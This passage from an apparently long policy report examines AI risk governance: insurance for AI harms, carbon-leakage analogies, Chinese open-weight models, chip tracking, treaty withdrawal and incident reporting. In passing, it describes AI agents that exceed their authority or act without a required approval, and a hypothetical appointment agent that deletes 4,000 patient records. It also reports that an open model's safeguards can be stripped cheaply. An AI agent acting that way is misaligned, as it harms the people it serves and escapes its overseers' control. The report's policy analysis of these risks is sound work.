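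Trout replies that insurers don't need an exact price to refuse cover to companies without certain protections, as some cyber insurers do. Even a premium based only on a developer's size would discourage reckless expansion, though it would not reward careful engineering. A specialised insurer could borrow engineers from the developers. If developers wouldn't form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool, much as they did for nuclear power.

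This would make an AI insurer more like the nuclear pool than a cyber insurer. But the cover Trout suggests, $2 billion or more, is small compared with the losses in question. In the earlier example of a possible $1 trillion loss, $2 billion of cover would add only $2 million to what the $300 million precaution was worth to the developer. Almost all of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, which a government inspector could also impose.

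Schwarcz and Wolff prefer mandatory reporting, audits and tests. They point out that Congress did not pass a general law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting on insurance. They think an earlier law would have made cyber insurance stronger. Reporting is therefore useful whichever side is right about insurance.

### What insurers cover and exclude for AI

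More than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that it falls under policies that do not mention AI, according to the insurance broker Aon (cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*). A company with such a policy may be able to claim for an accident involving an AI agent, but its premium includes no charge for that risk. Insurers treated terrorism much the same way before 2001.

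Many insurers are now preparing to exclude harm from AI. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes it as covering "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so a plaintiff's allegation might be enough to remove the cover.

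CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites reporting that state insurance officials have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage. Insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a review described in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. They have so far added few of these exclusions to policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to switch insurers if theirs adds one.

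A few insurers sell policies written for AI. The limits below come from CSIS and Hindustan Times.

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by an AI model, including performance below an agreed level | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | AI risks, including those from agents | $50 million |
| Armilla | False or inaccurate output, poor performance, breaches of regulations | $25 million |
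| AXA XL | Tampered training data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies using their own models | Not stated |

In January 2027, Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will start offering a policy for small businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy will cover agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval.

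Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers sort AI risks by type, with some covering inaccurate models, for instance, and others deepfake fraud. They relied on insurers' public statements, which probably overstate what insurers would pay. Most of the difficulties they found have precedents in other kinds of insurance, but they think the dependence of thousands of companies on the same few models is new.

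Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are unrelated, it will seldom pay more than $130 million, and it can set its premiums accordingly. If all the customers use one model and the errors come from a single flaw in it, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is still $100 million a year, but it would take a century of premiums at that level to cover one bad year.

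Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. CSIS notes that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion in direct damage. The company sells insurance, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but even a tenth of that figure would be more than 30 times OpenAI's cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told reporters that the billions of dollars of cover the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise for a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing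 Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to several hundred million dollars of coverage, for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit. Cyber premiums are typically between 0.05% and 0.5%. At 8%, the insurer would break even if it paid the full amount once every 12 or 13 years. The high price probably reflects the insurer's uncertainty more than the risk itself. Charging every developer that much could slow the industry down, but it would not reward developers for having better safeguards.

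CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, in which the government would pay for catastrophic AI losses above the amount that private insurers could bear. Governments did this for nuclear power and, after major attacks, for terrorism. A backstop would help victims and make ordinary cover easier to buy, but private premiums would then reflect only the losses below that amount. The American terrorism backstop doesn't charge insurers in advance for covering the largest losses. A government that did charge developers for an AI backstop would have to calculate the price itself, which would be as difficult as setting a tax on catastrophic risk, because the charge would be such a tax.

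### What would settle the question

The quickest test would be to compare premiums for developers with different safeguards. A regulator could ask every AI insurer to quote for pairs of imaginary developers with the same revenue, models and customers. One developer in each pair would test its agents in a sealed environment, and the other would leave its test machines connected to the internet. If the quotes were nearly the same, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right about AI as well. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of the product, which gives some reason to expect a difference for routine errors.

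The difference in premiums would also have to be large enough to affect a developer's decisions. Cover of $300 million at 8% costs $24 million a year. A developer that halved its premium would save $12 million, which would not persuade it to spend $50 million on a safeguard. Even perfectly accurate premiums of that size would have little effect on a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

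Researchers could then check whether premiums follow the risk, as they did with the nuclear surcharges. They would compare each developer's premium with its models' results in independent tests and with its later incidents. To find out whether insurance changes behaviour, they would do better to study businesses that use AI agents, because there are thousands of them. An insurer could offer a random half of its customers a discount for requiring human approval of large payments. If 5% of customers normally had a claim each year, and everyone offered the discount adopted the rule, about 900 customers in each half would be enough to detect whether the rule halved claims.

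A good result there would not prove that insurers can price a catastrophe. The best available check is the one researchers applied to nuclear premiums, which compares the risk implied by the premium with the record of near misses. If a developer's premium implied one catastrophe in 1,000 years, but a single remaining safeguard had prevented its models from causing one three times this year, the premium would almost certainly be too low. Insurers can't make that comparison without reports of near misses, which current laws mostly do not require.

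## Do the rules reach developers abroad and open models?

A developer could escape an expensive premium, or any other rule, by moving to a country that doesn't impose it. Climate economists have studied the same problem, which they call carbon leakage. If a carbon price makes European steelworks cut 100 tonnes of emissions, and foreign steelworks emit 27 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 27% and world emissions fall by only 73 tonnes.

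### How much carbon pricing has leaked

The 27% figure is the average from 25 modelling studies reviewed in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026). The estimates ranged from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions abroad fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread.

Studies of what companies actually did give less cause for alarm about trade. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of carbon markets on international trade, but most of those studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper on manufacturing in 49 countries, covers a wider range of climate policies. It puts the median leakage rate at about 3% and the average at 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies and in industries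 such as basic metals.

Companies covered by carbon markets in the EU and China did make more of their new investments in places without one. This happened in China even though permits there cost only about $5 a tonne on average. The owner of an old steelworks can leave it where it is and build the next one elsewhere. AI regulators should probably watch for the same shift, which could happen faster because developers have built large data centres in months.

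Leakage could also do more damage in AI than in climate policy. If 27% of a carbon cut leaks, emissions still fall by the other 73%. But suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, about 5% in total, and a rule halves the risk at each. If one of them moves abroad and drops its precautions, raising its risk to 3%, the total returns to about 5%, even though the other four have complied.

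### The EU's carbon border charge

Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emit when making steel, aluminium, cement and a few other products. Importers need one certificate per tonne of carbon dioxide and must hand in the first certificates by September 30, 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. The certificate price follows the price in the EU carbon market, and the charge gradually replaces the free permits that protected European factories.

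Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €80 per tonne emitted. Once the free permits have ended, a European steelmaker and an importer each pay €160. If the foreign steelmaker already paid €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer deducts €20 and pays €140. This gives foreign governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price and keep the money. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* explains that an independent certifier must confirm any deduction based on actual payments.

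Importers can still avoid the EU's carbon border charge by bringing in a finished washing machine instead of the steel to make one. The Commission has proposed covering 180 such products from 2028, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission*. The EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional deal on strengthening the charge on December 1 (Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026)).

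A harder problem is that exporters can send Europe their cleanest goods and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, estimates that the charge on Chinese goods would eventually be €1,385 million a year if the goods had China's average emissions, but only €303 million if China reserved its cleanest products for Europe. China could do this without reducing its total emissions, and it would be easy because the flat steel it sends to Europe is only 0.8% of what it makes.

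In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered the leakage rate by about eight percentage points, which would reduce a 27% rate to about 19%. Wider participation may reduce leakage more. One study they cite found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

### How AI activity can escape

An AI developer can get around a national rule by training and using its models in another country, or by publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. Customs officers can weigh imported steel, but they can't check a model the same way because it is a file. If a company uses a model only inside its own offices abroad, nothing crosses the border.

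Complying with today's laws costs too little to give developers much reason to move. But if one country banned large training runs, developers in other countries could continue them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

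In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending is a poor measure of how many people use these models (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

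A model's origin can also be hard to trace. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it had built it on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The chairmen want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

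Airbnb and DoorDash adopted these Chinese models because they were cheap and adaptable, not to escape regulation. Their use therefore shows a gap in the rules more than leakage caused by them. American law can still reach a company that runs a Chinese model in the United States, but it has much less power over the model's developer or a criminal who downloads the same model.

Such misuse has already happened. The House report cites public accounts of an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It also describes an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars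 of computing can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

### The dispute over distillation

The chairmen say that much of China's progress depends on distillation, and they accuse major Chinese developers of using fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models for training. The committees accept that distillation can be a legitimate method, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*, but they object to how these companies did it.

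The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits China's open ecosystem with keeping its developers near the frontier despite a shortage of computing power, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*.

How much an American limit would achieve depends on whether Chinese developers mostly copy American models or do their own research. If they depend heavily on copying, a pause in the United States would slow them too, because they would have nothing newer to copy. If they rely mostly on their own research, a pause would let them overtake American companies sooner. American developers could test how much copying matters by blocking suspicious accounts and checking whether Chinese models then improved more slowly.

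### Why training is easier to control than use

Advanced computing is concentrated in a few places. In 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers and China had about 15%, although the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's total. A handful of companies also design and manufacture the chips.

Large training runs are easier for a regulator to find because they need thousands of chips, and a building that holds that many is hard to hide. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 200 years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in US state laws.

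Concentration helps much less once the model exists. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. At a tenth of their full speed, the same 16 chips could run a 100-billion-parameter model and produce 8,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a criminal group. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

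Controls on training can delay a dangerous capability, but they cannot recall it once someone has published the model's weights. Regulators then have to rely on rules for the businesses that run the model and on better defences.

### Conditions on market access

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Like the EU's carbon border charge, it uses access to European customers to influence producers abroad. According to EsadeGeo's *Climate Dumping and the Limits of CBAM* (2025), supporters of the border charge also hope foreign governments will copy the EU's rules, a pattern known as the Brussels effect.

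The threat of losing market access can make foreign developers follow a rule when complying costs them less than leaving. A developer that earns $3 billion a year in Europe will spend $100 million on tests and paperwork to stay there. But if a European rule delayed its next model worldwide and cost it $5 billion, it might give up the European market. The EU can therefore probably get foreign developers to submit reports and evaluations, but probably can't get them to halt training.

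Developers could also copy the steel exporters and sell Europe a safer version of a model while using a riskier one at home. This would protect European customers from everyday faults, but not from an attack launched elsewhere with the riskier version. The AI Office would do better to ask how a company tests and secures all its models than to inspect only the version sold in Europe.

A foreign developer that gives its model away is harder to influence. The Act exempts free and open models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk, and a fine based on turnover is difficult to collect from a company with no European sales or offices. The EU could instead put duties on the cloud services and businesses that host the model in Europe. These companies would risk losing European business if they didn't comply, but someone running the model on a private machine could ignore the rule.

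The border charge's system of deductions is worth copying. A European regulator could accept an audit done under another country's law if an accredited auditor confirmed that the tests had taken place. New York's RAISE Act already allows something similar within the United States, letting the state accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own (Carnegie Endowment (2026)). Accepting equivalent audits would lower the cost of complying in several places at once and so reduce developers' incentive to move.

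### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Plan A, whose permits for chips and robots would cap computing power, would also track the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out the rules. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts about their work and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, either the United States or China could switch off the chips in any of these data centres.

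Smuggling is an obvious weakness. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) describes legal and illegal ways China has obtained the technology it needs despite American export controls. Registration and inspections in both countries would make smuggling harder than export controls alone do, but governments would also have to find the chips that companies had already sold.

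Many readers of Plan A objected that it would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules resemble those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and most people never notice. According to the post, chips would cost perhaps a few percent more, and the Trump administration adopted several similar controls in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, with little public protest.

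That argument is a good defence of registering factories, but it is weaker support for monitoring what data centres do. If people and businesses come to rely on AI for most of their work, equipment that lets a government check what the chips are doing could also let it read what people ask. Plan A calls for consumer services that keep no record of conversations, but a government could adopt the monitoring without that protection. Critics also fear that a country could threaten to use the off switch in an unrelated dispute. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for weeks about whether a model was dangerous enough to justify switching off the chips.

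Plan A would restrict consumer devices such as laptops and phones only if their production approached twice today's level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. Manufacturers could then redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Others object that governments would end up licensing these devices, but ordinary devices contain nothing comparable to an H100 chip, which costs about $40,000. Plan A estimates that someone would need to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. The largest successful training run across multiple locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips.

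This is reassuring for now, but the estimate will not hold if training methods keep improving. At Epoch AI's central rate of a tenfold gain each year, training a model that takes 5–10% of the world's devices today would take 0.05–0.1% in two years. That would still be millions of devices, and linking them would be difficult, but criminals have hijacked networks of that size. Plan A may add to the problem by requiring companies to publish their research, since a hidden project could use the same methods.

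Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, without trying to remove existing ones. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this would reduce people's freedom somewhat, but doubts that companies would give away models that by then might cost $10 billion to train. A ban in the United States alone would achieve little, because most leading open models are Chinese. An effective ban would have to be part of an agreement that China enforced on its own companies.

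### Treaties and the cost of leaving

A country that joins such an agreement can later leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms of eight agreements on weapons and the environment. Most let a member withdraw after giving notice, usually between three months and two years. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice used the exit clause of the Paris Agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members do not recognise the withdrawal.

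Penalties for leaving a treaty are useful only if members also get caught when they cheat, because a treaty can keep all its members and still fail. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, whose trade measures penalised non-members. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention either, yet Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it.

Finke proposes a five-year AI treaty that limits training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members would have time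 to withdraw and stay ahead.

The four months' notice would offer little protection if the United States or China left. Either country would already have large data centres running existing models, and could switch those centres to training as soon as the notice ended. Finke assumes that members would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but that motive may not be enough when a country believes that leaving would give it a decisive lead.

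Governments could discourage withdrawal by agreeing in advance that a country that left would lose access to new chips, manufacturing equipment and other members' markets. This would deter a small country more than the United States, which leads in chip design, or China, which controls many of the materials and goods that other members need. Letting members switch off each other's chips would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also make governments more reluctant to join. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, so broad membership would help keep members in as well as reduce leakage.

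### Reporting by companies that use open models

Incident reporting could cover open models without a treaty. Matias and Zhang argued in October 2026 that New York's law does not cover them or many AI agents, because its duties fall on the companies that train frontier models. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. A less capable model with access to a company's email and bank account may be more dangerous than a frontier model that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would therefore judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

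Suppose a small software company builds an appointment agent on an open Chinese model and sells it to a dental clinic, where it deletes 4,000 patient records. The model's developer never sees the failure because the agent runs on somebody else's servers, but the software company has the logs and the clinic knows what it lost. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole chain from developer to user. A New York law will let members of the public report critical safety incidents (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), but the clinic's loss would not meet its definition of one.

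The main objection to wider duties is that they would burden small developers, which the state laws largely spare. If 50,000 businesses each spent 40 hours a year on safety plans and paperwork, the total would be two million hours, or about 1,000 full-time jobs. Some businesses would stop publishing free models or building on them, and the largest companies would gain.

This is a strong argument against giving small companies the full duties of a frontier developer, but a weak one against requiring a short report after serious harm. If one in 100 of those businesses had a reportable incident each year and each report took ten hours, the total would be 5,000 hours. Matias and Zhang also want states to build systems that reduce the burden of reporting. A sensible rule would put the duty on the company that operates the agent, since it usually has the logs. It would also let victims report,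 which matters most for deliberate misuse because criminals won't report their own attacks.

### What would settle the question

Regulators could check whether strict rules drive developers away by recording where each developer trains its models and builds new data centres. There are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics, but if several moved to the same lightly regulated country soon after a rule took effect, that would be fairly clear evidence that the rule drove them away.

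The most useful figure for open models is how long they take to match the dangerous abilities of closed ones. Independent testers could measure this gap by giving both the same tests on release. If open models keep catching up within five months, as Zhipu's apparently did in cyberattacks, controls on closed models give only five months to prepare. A two-year gap would make those controls much more valuable.

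A treaty would need a demonstrated way to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which they acknowledge could leak sensitive information. A less intrusive method might use a sealed computer that both governments trust. The data centre would record a coded fingerprint of each piece of its work, and the sealed computer would repeat a random sample and report only whether the results matched the records. If 1% of the records were false, repeating 300 pieces of work would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false record.

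The two governments could test this method in a working data centre. The operator would secretly include 20 forbidden training runs among several hundred permitted jobs. A separate team would try to extract the model's weights or users' conversations from whatever the inspectors received. If the inspectors caught all 20 runs, the governments could be 95% confident that the method detects at least 86% of such runs. To pass, the method would also have to produce few false alarms and leak no secrets.

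Even a perfect result would apply only to data centres that the inspectors knew about. To test the search for hidden ones, each government could have a small team conceal ten clusters of 1,000 chips in its own country and see how many the other side found within a year.
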